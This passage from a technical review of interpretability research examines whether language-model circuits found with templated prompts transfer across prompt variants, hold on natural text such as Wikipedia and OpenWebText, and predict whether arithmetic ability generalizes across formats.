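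*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports an agreement circuit that carries over much better. For most templates, copying the circuit's activations from one template into another controlled the verb there. The study also altered a template containing a prepositional phrase in six ways that moved the subject or the verb. On most of the altered versions, the circuit's score for reproducing the behaviour on its own was 81–88%, compared with 83% on the original. The exception was the version with an adverb inserted just before the verb.

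One template in that study, labelled SIMPLE, behaved differently. Activations from the other templates worked in SIMPLE, but activations from SIMPLE did not work in the others. This one-way transfer would make sense if the longer sentences need everything the simple ones need and something more.

The two agreement studies may be consistent with each other. Wu and colleagues counted the edges shared between circuits for single prompts, while *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* tested whether one circuit's activations could serve the same function in another template. Circuits could share few edges and still pass the second test if different edges carry the same information.

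Wu and colleagues also asked whether training could force a model to use one circuit for all templates. They studied code models in which training had set most weights to zero. Other researchers had found that such models have smaller and more readable circuits. With so few connections, a model might merge its circuits for different templates. The tasks included choosing the right closing quotation mark for a piece of text.

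The sparse models still used different circuits for different templates. Overlap between templates rose as the number of non-zero weights fell, but so did overlap between different tasks, which reached a level similar to the overlap between templates of the quotation-mark task. The rise may therefore come from the model reusing the same parts for more purposes rather than finding a single method for each task. Wu and colleagues leave open which explanation is correct.

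### Testing transfer on 136 pairs

The most systematic test is in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, by Rai, Geva and Yao. They made 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, addition, completing a repeated sequence, and entity binding, in which the model must recall which object is in which box. The variants of a task differed in syntax (such as active or passive voice), complexity (such as two or three people) or domain (such as names or single letters).

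For each variant, Rai and colleagues found a circuit with EAP-IG on 600 prompts, keeping the top 5% of edges. They then tested the circuit on 200 prompts from another variant and compared it with that variant's own circuit:

$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

Here $f(C_i, D_j)$ is the faithfulness of variant $i$'s circuit on variant $j$'s prompts. The published formula has the same form. Transfer from $i$ to $j$ fails if the shortfall is larger than the noise estimated by bootstrapping the test prompts. The table covers GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and leaves out tasks that a model couldn't do.

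| Task | Transfers both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The totals mostly reflect entity binding, which supplies 101 of the 136 pairs. The pairs are also not independent, because each variant appears in several of them. The answer differs by task. Only 3 of the 21 IOI pairs transferred both ways, a lower rate than for all tasks combined, while every sequence completion pair did.

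The rule also counts even a small measurable loss as a failure, but some losses were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Circuits transferred better between nearby positions than between distant ones.

One-way transfer, by far the most common result, has at least two explanations. One variant's mechanism may contain the other's, as when a circuit for adding three numbers also works for two. Or the two mechanisms may be distinct but overlap enough for one circuit to work adequately on the other variant. Rai and colleagues regard the seven pairs that failed in both directions as their strongest evidence for separate mechanisms.

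Edge overlap alone would not have distinguished pairs that transferred both ways from pairs that transferred only one way. Their median Jaccard indices were 0.54 and 0.55, compared with 0.45 for pairs that transferred neither way.

### One faithful circuit for two unrelated tasks

If a dataset contains prompts that rely on different mechanisms, the resulting circuit might work badly on some of them. Rai and colleagues tested this by mixing two tasks in equal parts and running circuit discovery as usual. These are the results for addition and entity binding in Llama-3.1-8B.

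| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, but the circuit from the mixture works on both. It is mostly the two single-task circuits combined. About 28% of its edges are in both, 15% are only in the addition circuit, 55% are only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% are in neither.

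An edge that matters for only one task can still rank highly when scores are averaged over a mixture of tasks. Suppose an edge scores 0.8 on every addition prompt and 0 on every entity-binding prompt. Its average over an equal mixture is 0.4, which can still be higher than the scores of most edges in the model. A large enough circuit therefore includes the important edges for both tasks. Llama-3.1-8B has on the order of a million edges, so a circuit made of the top 5% has tens of thousands, which is plenty for both.

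Rai and colleagues found the same pattern with other pairs of tasks, in the other two models, and with EAP and exact patching, so the result isn't an artefact of one gradient approximation. It means we can't conclude from a faithfulness of 0.9 on a set of IOI prompts, even a varied one, that the model handles them all the same way.

To address this, they group the prompts before averaging. They compute edge scores for each prompt separately and keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score. They then compress each prompt's set to 20 numbers, cluster the prompts with k-means, and run ordinary circuit discovery on each cluster. The method doesn't require labels for the task or variant each prompt came from.

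Clustering the prompts separated unrelated tasks perfectly. Within a task, it also largely separated the variants in the seven pairs where each variant's circuit had failed on the other. All of the IOI prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts landed in clusters dominated by one variant, compared with the 50% expected from random assignment. In four of the seven pairs, the resulting circuits were also clearly specialized, each being faithful to a different variant. Splitting the prompts at random produced some specialization in two pairs.

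On the other 129 pairs, however, the clusters were not consistently better than random splits. Rai and colleagues also had to tell the method how many variants there were, because its automatic rule made too many groups within a task. They treat the clusters as hypotheses to test. For now, grouping seems useful for finding large differences in mechanism but unreliable for subtle ones.

### Why did paraphrased datasets give similar circuits?

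Méloux and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Circuits from paraphrased datasets had a mean Jaccard index of 0.799, compared with 0.561 for circuits from bootstrap datasets. If these figures are taken at face value, rewording the prompts changes a circuit less than resampling them does.

The two averages don't cover exactly the same tasks, because Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the prompts for subject–verb agreement. On the five combinations of task and model that both averages include, the gap is even wider, at 0.80 for rewording and 0.43 for the bootstrap. But the bootstrap experiment probably used a different kind of prompt, so the independently generated datasets are a better baseline. They scored 0.75 on the same five combinations. Rewording therefore changed the circuits about as much as drawing new prompts did, which is much less surprising.

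*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) made a similar comparison for models that rate texts, for instance on how similar two sentences are. It used a version of EAP that tracks token positions, and its baseline was the difference between circuits found on two halves of the same data. Rewording the instruction changed a circuit about as much as switching halves did. In one case, the Jaccard index between the edges of the original and reworded circuits was 74.9%, compared with 65–70% for the two halves.

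Renaming the labels in front of each part of the prompt had a larger effect, lowering the overlap by another 10–25 percentage points. In the worst case, the overlap fell to about the level between two different rating tasks. The overlap in components stayed above 45% throughout, so the model kept using many of the same components while the connections between them shifted. The labels evidently matter more than the wording of the instruction, which a human reader would probably not guess.

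Paraphrased datasets can give similar circuits even when the circuits for single prompts group by wording, because each dataset mixes the wordings. Suppose wordings A and B use entirely different sets of ten edges, every dataset contains both wordings in equal numbers, and the researcher keeps the top 20 edges. Each dataset then produces nearly the same 20-edge circuit, with a Jaccard index close to 1, although a prompt with wording A shares no edges with a prompt with wording B. The mixture experiment has the same structure, but with two tasks instead of two wordings.

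Méloux and colleagues say only that they paraphrased the prompts. If each of their datasets mixed several wordings, the high overlap could occur even if every wording used a different circuit. If each dataset had its own wording, the overlap shows that the selected edges carry over between wordings, but few edges were selected. The strongest few could well be common to all wordings while thousands of weaker ones differ.

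The studies differ in nearly every other respect too.

| Study | What varied | One circuit for each | Circuit size | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | Added sentences that repeat a name | Type of prompt | 110–130 edges | Path patching |
| Franco and colleagues | Name order and 15 wordings | Prompt | About 150–215 edges | ACC++ |
| Wu and colleagues | Templates | Prompt | Enough for an average unfaithfulness below 0.2 | CEAP |
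| Rai and colleagues | Syntax, complexity or domain | Variant | 5% of all edges | EAP-IG |
| Méloux and colleagues | Paraphrases | Dataset | About 7–20 edges on IOI | EAP-IG |
| *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* | Instruction or labels | Dataset | 50–200 edges | Position-aware EAP |

Circuits found for single prompts will nearly always look more varied than circuits found for datasets, because using many prompts averages out each prompt's peculiarities and the method's errors. Variants such as "two people" and "three people" also differ in more than wording. The evidence suggests that modest rewording usually leaves the main components in place, while changes to the prompt's structure often alter the connections between them and sometimes break the circuit.

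Franco and colleagues suggest that groups of prompts could also explain the instability that Méloux and colleagues found under resampling. This may explain some of the instability, since two samples will contain slightly different mixes of templates, and errors tend to be correlated among prompts from the same template. But differences in wording can't explain why the Llama models' circuits for Greater-Than were among the least stable, because the usual dataset for that task has only one template.

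### Is there one circuit per task?

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* warns against inferring different mechanisms from different edges. Its circuits for copying common and rare words had different edges but worked about equally well on each other's prompts. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue, and to ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer after another. Direct ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the tests detected the difference in both the circuits' edges and their performance.

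This makes the negative result on copying more convincing, but it concerns the choice of words within a fixed format, so it doesn't contradict Rai and colleagues, who applied the same kind of transfer test to larger changes and found many failures. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also shows why the tests have to select individual edges. Keeping all the outgoing connections of each selected component, rather than only the selected edges, raised the circuits' accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. With so much of the model left intact, a circuit may appear to transfer even if its own edges aren't enough.

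If a circuit found on one wording fails on another, the circuit is too narrow, but this doesn't quite show that the model uses a separate mechanism for each wording. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) searched repeatedly for circuits for the same task while penalising overlap with those already found, and obtained several that were sparse and faithful but had little in common. If one wording has several faithful circuits, a researcher may happen to select one that fails on a second wording and miss another that would work on both.

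Researchers disagree about what to do with the idea of a task circuit. Wu and colleagues propose reversing the definition, so that a task is the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. Researchers would then not have to group prompts by intuition, which is a poor guide to which prompts a model processes in the same way. But the claim "this circuit performs the task" would become true by definition, and which prompts count as part of the task would depend on the method, the circuit size and the overlap required. The definition also gives no way to tell in advance whether a new prompt belongs to the task. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way yet to decide which templates share a circuit.

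Franco and colleagues would keep the task as humans define it and describe it as a family of mechanisms. They represent each group of prompts by the circuit with the smallest total distance to the others in its group. This seems the most useful approach where the groups are clear, because readers can see which prompts each explanation covers. It works less well in Gemma-2 2B, where neither name order nor wording defines the groups, and a single representative circuit would hide most of the variation.

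Wu and colleagues also doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task, because the number of possible templates is unlimited. They add that a model with a separate method for each template is inefficient, and that interventions on a circuit may have the wrong effect on untested templates. The worry about interventions is well founded, given their example of a reversed preference. The argument from unlimited templates is weaker, because an unlimited number of templates could still share a few circuits, and their own agreement templates fell into only two groups. The mixture experiment also suggests that a large enough circuit can be faithful to very different prompts. Such a circuit could cover the whole task but explain little, because it would combine several mechanisms.

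A researcher could estimate how often a circuit fails on new templates without trying them all, by finding the circuit on some templates and testing it on others drawn at random from the wordings that the claim covers. If the circuit is faithful on all of 20 new templates, the failure rate among such wordings is below 14% with 95% confidence. If it is faithful on all of 60, the bound falls to 5%. Drawing the templates at random is hard, because a researcher who writes the list by hand will tend to leave out wordings that researchers don't think of.

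## Do components found on templates play the same role in natural text?

A hand-written list of templates can leave out some kinds of sentences. Text from books, articles and web pages avoids these gaps because nobody wrote it for the experiment, but few studies have tested whether results found with templates also hold on such text.

### Why patching is harder without a template

In the Greater-Than prompt "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", a researcher can replace "1741" with "1701" without changing anything else. A news story has no such obvious change to make, and the choice can affect the result. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) traces contributions within a single prompt instead of patching. It found that the heads known from patching studies stayed important when the start year ended in 01 but became less important when it ended in 00. It criticises patching for depending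 on the contrast a researcher chooses.

Most behaviours are also rare. Suppose a situation like IOI comes up at one token in 10,000, and a head adds 1 logit there and nothing elsewhere. Its mean effect over the whole corpus is 0.0001 logits, with a standard deviation of about 0.01, so the CV is 100. Estimating that mean to within 10% would take about 3.8 million independent tokens, whereas a few hundred prompts from a template are often enough. Even tiny contributions from the head on other tokens may outweigh, in the mean, the one the researcher cares about.

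Natural sentences vary in length, so the subject may be the second token in one and the ninth in another. Averaging position by position then mixes unrelated words. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) instead labels spans by their role, so that "war" and "Black Plague" both count as the subject of a Greater-Than sentence. This works as long as the examples share a broad structure, which two random paragraphs from the web usually don't.

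Finally, several mechanisms may produce the same word. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes heads that copy tokens from heads that copy meanings. Removing the token-copying heads from Llama-2-7B destroyed its ability to copy nonsense, but didn't affect its accuracy at giving synonyms. When a passage repeats a meaningful phrase, both kinds of head can presumably help, so removing one kind may change little.

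### Filtering, ablating and building pairs

The simplest solution is to search a corpus for places where the behaviour occurs. Xu used random tokens to find induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. To check them on natural text, Xu took passages from OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, and kept only the positions where the next token had already appeared in the passage. This filter is easy to apply but loose, because it also keeps words like "the", which recur often and which the model can predict without copying.

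Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, searched models' weights, without using any sentences, for heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "1" into "2". They counted a head if it did this for more than half of a list of numbers, days, months and letters. In the models' training text, these heads were important for predicting successions, such as the next number in a numbered list. The heads also did other jobs that testing on word lists could not have revealed.

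Researchers can also ablate a component over the whole corpus. This needs no corrupted prompt, because they can replace the component's output with its average over many passages, or with its value on one other passage, as in *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*. They then look at the tokens where the component matters most. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) studied the heads of Pythia-1B on 1 million tokens of the model's training data, then averaged each head's results over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest.

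Researchers can study a head at the positions in natural text where a behaviour occurs, which shows whether the head matters when the model does that behaviour. They can also pick the positions where the head has a large effect and look at what the model is doing there, which can reveal an unexpected role. With the second method, they have to interpret the examples, and the head may play a different role at the tokens they left out.

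Building pairs from real sentences allows ordinary patching but takes the most work, because the researcher has to find suitable sentences and edit each one by hand to create its counterpart. Labelled corpora can save some of this work. For example, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) derived a direction for positive and negative sentiment from a template about films, and its other datasets included 10,662 sentences from real reviews that people had already labelled.

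### Head 10.7 and copy suppression

Head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7) of GPT-2 small is one of the "negative name movers" in the IOI circuit. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it attends to "Mary" and lowers that name's logit, even though "Mary" is the right answer. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports Wang and colleagues' guess that such heads make the model's prediction less confident to avoid a high loss, the penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability.

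*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied the same head on OpenWebText and found a broader role. When earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the context, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers that token's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again, and suppressing it makes "war" more likely.

They first looked at the 5% of completions where the head had the greatest effect, which accounted for half of its total reduction in loss. Of the completions they sampled from this group, 80% fitted the description, meaning that a token from the context was among the model's ten most likely predictions before the head acted, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten whose logits it lowered most.

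The head's weights also supported this. For 85% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. For 96%, when a token is predicted, the head attends to that token more than to any other. These checks use idealised inputs, but they involve no prompts, so the results can't be an artefact of a template.

To measure how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else that the head does. At each position, its output is a sum of contributions from earlier tokens. They kept the contributions only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicted would come next, and averaged out the rest. From each remaining contribution, they kept only the part that lowers the logit of the token it came from. They then computed

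$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{CSPA}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{MA}}}.$$

$\overline{D}_{\text{CSPA}}$ is the average change in the model's output probabilities after this ablation, and $\overline{D}_{\text{MA}}$ is the average change after replacing the head's entire direct contribution with its mean. Both measure change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. If the full replacement changed the output by 0.10 and this ablation changed it by 0.02, copy suppression would explain 80% of the head's effect. The measured figure was 76.9%, rising to 88.1% in the 1% of completions where removing the head changed the output most.

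That number depends heavily on the metric. It becomes 82% with the average change in loss, but only 45% with the average absolute change. The two differ because the head makes predictions worse on almost as many completions as it improves, and these changes cancel in the ordinary average. McDougall and colleagues attribute the 45% to the many completions where the head isn't very useful.

The ablation is also not very specific to head 10.7. Its two restrictions preserve more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, although head 10.7 has the highest score. The 76.9% is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if a typical head scored near zero. A stricter test, in which the head's attention could depend only on how strongly the model predicted each token, recovered 25% of the effect. This rose to 61% after the researchers allowed for related words and fitted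 an adjustment for every token. They accept that the head has other important functions. There is strong evidence that copy suppression is the head's main role, but exactly how much of its effect this explains is uncertain.

The results on IOI templates were correct about what the head does to the names. The name movers predict "Mary", which is already in the context, and the head suppresses it. The guess that the head hedges also holds up fairly well, since removing its direct contribution changed GPT-2 small from overconfident to underconfident overall. McDougall and colleagues leave open whether hedging is why such heads form.

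The templates did not reveal that head 10.7 responds to predictions rather than to names or indirect objects. In "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe passwords", it suppresses the prediction of a third "Adobe". The head appears harmful on IOI because the token that earlier layers predict by copying is nearly always the right answer there. In ordinary text, the copied token is often wrong, and suppressing it lowers the loss on average. A second artificial task would have given a hint of this, because the head also opposes copying more than any other head in the model when the prompt is a repeated sequence of random tokens.

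Copy suppression is also one reason a head's effect can vary between prompts, since the head can only suppress a token that already appeared in the prompt if earlier layers predict it. When McDougall and colleagues removed the three main name movers on IOI, head 10.7 and a similar head in the last layer suppressed the correct name less, which accounted for 39% of the compensation by later heads. A researcher who patches only the name movers would therefore underestimate their contribution.

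The rest of the IOI circuit may also have wider roles. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) identified the functions of heads from their weights and confirmed that all three main name movers copy names. It also found 21 other name-copying heads in GPT-2 small, only six of which Wang and colleagues had listed as backups, and found that the known name movers implement many other relations. Weights show what a head can do but not how often it does it, so it is still unclear how much these extra heads and functions matter in real text.

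### An agreement circuit tested on Wikipedia sentences

The clearest positive case comes from *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, which describes a circuit in the fully trained Pythia-1B that helps determine whether the model continues "The key to the cabinet" with "is" or "are". Ten MLP neurons process the subject's grammatical number, one attention head carries this information to the last word, and eight more neurons affect the choice of verb. The researchers found these components using 400 pairs from a single template and chose some of the components by hand.

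They measured the agreement gap $G$, the log-probability of the verb that suits the original sentence minus that of the other verb. If $G_b$ is the gap for the original sentence, $G_s$ the gap for its counterpart with the other number, and $G_{\text{patched}}$ the gap after copying the circuit's activations from the counterpart into the original, then

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{G_b - G_{\text{patched}}}{G_b - G_s}.$$

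On the original template, patching moved the gap from 3.48 to −2.30, while a complete switch would have moved it to −3.48. Sufficiency is the actual shift divided by the complete one, 5.78/6.96, or 83%. Necessity is the share of the gap that disappears when average activations replace the circuit's own.

| Test sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Original template ("The key to the cabinet") | 78% | 83% |
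| "The guard that liked the doctor" | 86% | 89% |
| "The guard that the doctor liked" | 76% | 80% |
| SIMPLE template ("The guard") | 67% | 78% |
| Original template, five alterations | – | 81–88% |
| Original template with an adverb ("The guard near the doctors often") | – | 42% |
| 80 sentences from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

For the last row, the researchers collected sentence openings such as "The walls of the nave are" and wrote counterparts such as "The wall of the nave is". The circuit did about as well on these as on its own template. It also worked with new subjects (82%) or new verbs (85%) in the template, so it doesn't depend on the specific words they used to find it.

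The Wikipedia sentences, however, are natural mainly in their vocabulary. All 80 begin with "The", and in 76 of them a preposition such as "of" or "in" directly follows the subject noun, as in the template. The prompts also contain no text before the sentence. The results are therefore good evidence that the circuit works on real sentences of one grammatical type, but much weaker evidence about running prose. A necessity of 73% also implies that about a quarter of the model's preference survives without the circuit, and the researchers say that another head and some neurons at the preposition also carry number information.

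The circuit fails most seriously when an adverb comes before the verb, which the 80 sentences couldn't have revealed because none of them has an adverb there. When an adverb was added to the template, patching reduced the gap from 3.70 to 0.56, so the model still preferred the original verb on average. The researchers suspect that the circuit's last eight neurons are specific to predictions that come straight after a noun phrase. Adverbs often come before verbs in English, so this failure could matter a good deal in natural text.

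The other failure was milder, since activations from SIMPLE still transferred weakly to the longer templates. Their sufficiency was 53–59% in the three longer templates, compared with 97% for activations from "The guard that liked the doctor" in the original template. This may be because the subject in SIMPLE is also the last word of the prompt, so the model processes the noun and predicts the verb at the same position. In the longer sentences, it has to carry the information from one position to another.

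The same result may not hold for every agreement circuit. Wu and colleagues found that two families of agreement templates in GPT-2 small had circuits that shared almost no edges.

### Do any components lose their role in natural text?

There seems to be no well-documented case in which patching on templates singled out a component and a later test found that it had no measurable role in natural text. The nearest examples differ from this in important ways.

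*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* found that Llama-2-7B can give synonyms without its token-copying heads. But the synonym task was an artificial one, a numbered vocabulary list, and the model's accuracy was low even with those heads intact. The result also varied by model. In Pythia-6.9B, removing the token-copying heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms as well, and the paper has no good explanation for the difference.

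Researchers find retrieval heads by hiding an answer among irrelevant passages and looking for heads that copy it into the output. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) cites evidence that heads found this way generalise poorly across domains, and suggests that the test misses heads that retrieve by meaning. On this evidence, the heads still play a limited role in other domains. The test also ranks heads by how they copy, not by patching.

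The evidence is stronger for induction heads. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) selected heads by how strongly they match a repeated prefix, then replaced the outputs of the top 1% and 3% with averages. This harmed the models' ability to learn from examples in the prompt far more than replacing the outputs of random heads from the same layers. However, tasks with worked examples are more regular than ordinary prose.

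Artificial prompts can also make a useful head look unimportant. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) notes that, without a start-of-sequence token, some heads that matched prefixes in real text would have scored unusually low on its synthetic sequences. A researcher who screened heads on sequences without the token would have dropped these heads before testing them on natural text.

The lack of clear failures is only mildly reassuring, because few researchers have looked for them and a missing role is hard to prove. Any head whose role is rarely needed will have an average effect close to zero over a whole corpus. Later components can also compensate for a removed head, so a small effect on the output doesn't mean that the head was doing nothing. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* found such compensation, though incomplete, for many late heads in several model families.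 To show that a role has disappeared, a researcher would have to test positions where the behaviour occurs and find that the whole confidence interval lies below a minimum effect chosen in advance. Reporting the head's direct contribution would also help, because later compensation can't mask it.

### One corpus can mislead too

Natural text is itself a mixture of different kinds of text, and a neuron can seem to represent something different in each. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this without using patching. They tried to work out what neurons in BERT's final layer represent by reading the ten sentences that activated each one most. Among Quora questions, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, its top sentences began with dates, and in novels they described people taking out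 objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

Across four collections of text, the 25 BERT neurons that Bolukbasi and colleagues examined showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the lists of sentences that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of lists of random sentences. But they also saw one in 82% of the lists for random directions in BERT's activation space, so a clear pattern in one collection is poor evidence that a neuron has a meaning of its own. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to the layout of that space, where each collection occupies its own region and similar sentences lie close together. The top sentences in almost any direction will therefore have something in common.

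Patching is less prone to this illusion because it measures a change in the output, but researchers can still be misled if they read the most affected examples and name a role from them. McDougall and colleagues guarded against this by also checking the weights and by running their ablation on typical completions as well as extreme ones. Their 76.9% comes from a single corpus of web pages, though, and copy suppression might explain much less of the head's effect in computer code, where variable names repeat constantly and copying them is often right. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several datasets, which would be fairly easy here because the ablation needs neither labels nor matched pairs.

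## Does a circuit's transfer predict whether the model's ability transfers?

Suppose a researcher finds a circuit for addition on prompts such as "44 + 22 =", but the circuit is inactive on "forty-four plus twenty-two equals". If the model still answers 66, some other mechanism did the addition, and the claim that this circuit performs addition was too broad. If the model answers incorrectly, it may not have added the numbers at all.

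| | Model is right on the new format | Model is wrong on the new format |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit active | The patching result generalizes | Something before or after the circuit goes wrong |
| Circuit inactive | Another mechanism does the job, so the patching result doesn't generalize | The ability doesn't transfer, so the patching result is untested here |

Only the bottom-left cell counts against the patching result. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* gives an example from entity binding, where a circuit for objects near the start of a list failed on later objects that the model could still handle. Faithfulness alone can't distinguish the two columns, because it compares the circuit with the full model regardless of whether the model is right. Researchers therefore also need to report the model's accuracy on the new format.

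If the model fails much more often than it succeeds when a circuit is inactive, the circuit's inactivity can also be used to predict failure. Several studies have tested whether circuits can predict performance in this way.

### Arithmetic in numerals and in words

*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (De Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on 2,000 addition and subtraction problems in numerals and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Each problem had a partner with the signs flipped, such as 44 − 22 for 44 + 22.

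Attribution patching usually measures the effect on the right answer, which makes little sense when the model seldom gives it. De Varda and colleagues used the model's own answers instead. If the model answers $\hat{y}$ to the original problem and $\hat{y}'$ to its partner, the score on a prompt $z$ is

$$m(z) = \log P(\hat{y} \mid z) - \log P(\hat{y}' \mid z),$$

which they rescaled to be 1 on the original and 0 on the partner. They scored every MLP neuron at the last token of the prompt and averaged over the problems in numerals, the format that models handle best. The top 1% of neurons formed the numeric circuit.

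They used the Jaccard index to compare this circuit with the top 1% of neurons for each verbal format. For each individual problem, they summed the attribution scores of the numeric circuit's neurons to get the problem's "loading".

| Format | Median accuracy | Mean overlap with numeric circuit | Correlation of overlap with accuracy, across models | Median correlation of loading with correctness, across problems |
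|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 87.4% | – | – | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) | 0.29 |

An index of 0.145 means that about a quarter of the English circuit's neurons also belong to the numeric circuit, compared with 1% for random sets of that size. The ranking of the formats is weak evidence, because there are only three formats and models were probably trained on more English than Spanish or Italian. The correlations across models are based on 13 points, and the 95% interval for English runs from roughly 0.34 to 0.92. Model size may also explain the correlations, since larger models may have both more overlap and better arithmetic.

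The results for single problems are more convincing, since they hold the model and language fixed. Loading correlated significantly with correctness in 12 of the 13 models for English, 11 for Spanish and 9 for Italian. Models were nearly always wrong when loading was low, and more likely to be right when it was high, though they still often failed. Low loading therefore predicts failure better than high loading predicts success. But failure is easy to predict in Italian, because the median model got 93% of the problems wrong.

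General difficulty could still explain the link. A problem with three long numbers is hard in any format, and that difficulty might both weaken the circuit's scores and lead to a wrong answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, de Varda and colleagues compared loading with four other predictors in one regression. Two were probes trained on 2,000 other problems written in numerals to predict whether the model would be right. The other two were measures of the model's confidence, including entropy, which is higher when probability is spread over many next tokens.

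Loading remained significant in all three languages and did at least as well as either probe. In English, it explained 11.0% of the variance in correctness, and entropy explained 11.9%. But entropy explained much more than loading in Spanish (20.4% against 5.3%) and Italian (11.1% against 6.0%), and measuring it doesn't require finding a circuit. A probe trained on some labelled English problems might well have beaten both loading and entropy, so the comparison with probes is less impressive than it sounds. The regression also left out the number of digits, terms and carries, which would have been the most direct control for difficulty.

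De Varda and colleagues also built samples in which the model was right on 80% of problems in every format. A circuit from any of the four formats then predicted correctness in all the others, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.53. They attribute this to a shared arithmetic circuit, but we would also expect it if easy problems produced high loadings on almost any relevant circuit. Measuring loading on the circuit for an unrelated task would be a useful control.

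That control matters because circuits for different tasks can be very similar. Li and Subramani used EAP-IG to find circuits of heads and MLP blocks in the Gemma 2 models. The Jaccard index between any two tasks' circuits ranged from 0.62 to 1.00, and the circuits for IOI and Boolean logic were identical. The arithmetic study used neurons, which distinguish tasks better.

The overlap between two circuits doesn't always predict whether one will work in place of the other. *Discursive Circuits* (2025) compared circuits for 13 relations between pieces of text, such as one giving the reason for another. Overlap had no correlation with a circuit's faithfulness on another relation ($r = -0.007$), perhaps because nearly all pairs shared between 80 and 120 of their 200 edges. In one case where circuits were applied to a dataset with a different labelling scheme, the correlation was 0.44.

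In all 13 models, De Varda and colleagues ran the sign-flipped problem and replaced the numeric circuit's activations with those from the original problem. This restored more of the model's preference for its original answer on problems it got right than on problems it got wrong. The correlation between restoration and correctness was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, and larger than for random neurons from the same layers. The main result is therefore not an artefact of the gradient approximation. But the patch restores the model's own answer, right or wrong, so it doesn't show that engaging the circuit more strongly would correct a wrong answer.

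### Circuit stability across subtasks

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, compared circuits between versions of a task that a competent model should handle in the same way. Sun kept the EAP-IG scores of all edges instead of applying a cut-off, which avoids the problem of edges that barely make it into the circuit. If $c_s$ is the list of scores for subtask $s$, the model's stability is

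$$\mathbb{E}_{s,s'}\big[\rho(c_s, c_{s'})\big],$$

where $\rho$ is the rank correlation and the average is over pairs of subtasks. Sun calls a model $\varepsilon$-circuit stable if this average exceeds $\varepsilon$ for every way of dividing up the task that the researcher considers.

The first test was addition in Gemma 2 2B. Each number had one to eight digits, which gave 64 subtasks. Grouping subtasks whose circuits had a correlation of at least 0.6 gave about five clusters. Problems with a longer first number fell into a different cluster from those with a longer second number, although the order shouldn't matter. The model was also more accurate when the first number was longer, in some cases by over 20 percentage points.

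Sun says this indicates a "potential causal link" between unstable circuits and failures to generalize. The evidence is thin. Sun compares the clusters with a grid of accuracies but doesn't intervene on the circuits, and the number of digits could affect both the clusters and the accuracy. Longer numbers change how much the model has to track and where each digit sits in the prompt. Within two of the clusters, a curve fitted the decline in accuracy with $R^2$ above 0.99, but it had three free parameters and at most eight points to fit.

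The second test shows why circuit instability is hard to interpret without knowing the task. Phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, evaluated Boolean expressions with and without added brackets. In expressions that contain only "not", brackets never change the answer, yet the model used different circuits and its accuracy fell by 40%. With "and" or "or", brackets can change the answer, and the circuits differed again but accuracy was stable. Because the circuits differed in every case, a researcher would have needed to know beforehand which differences were appropriate.

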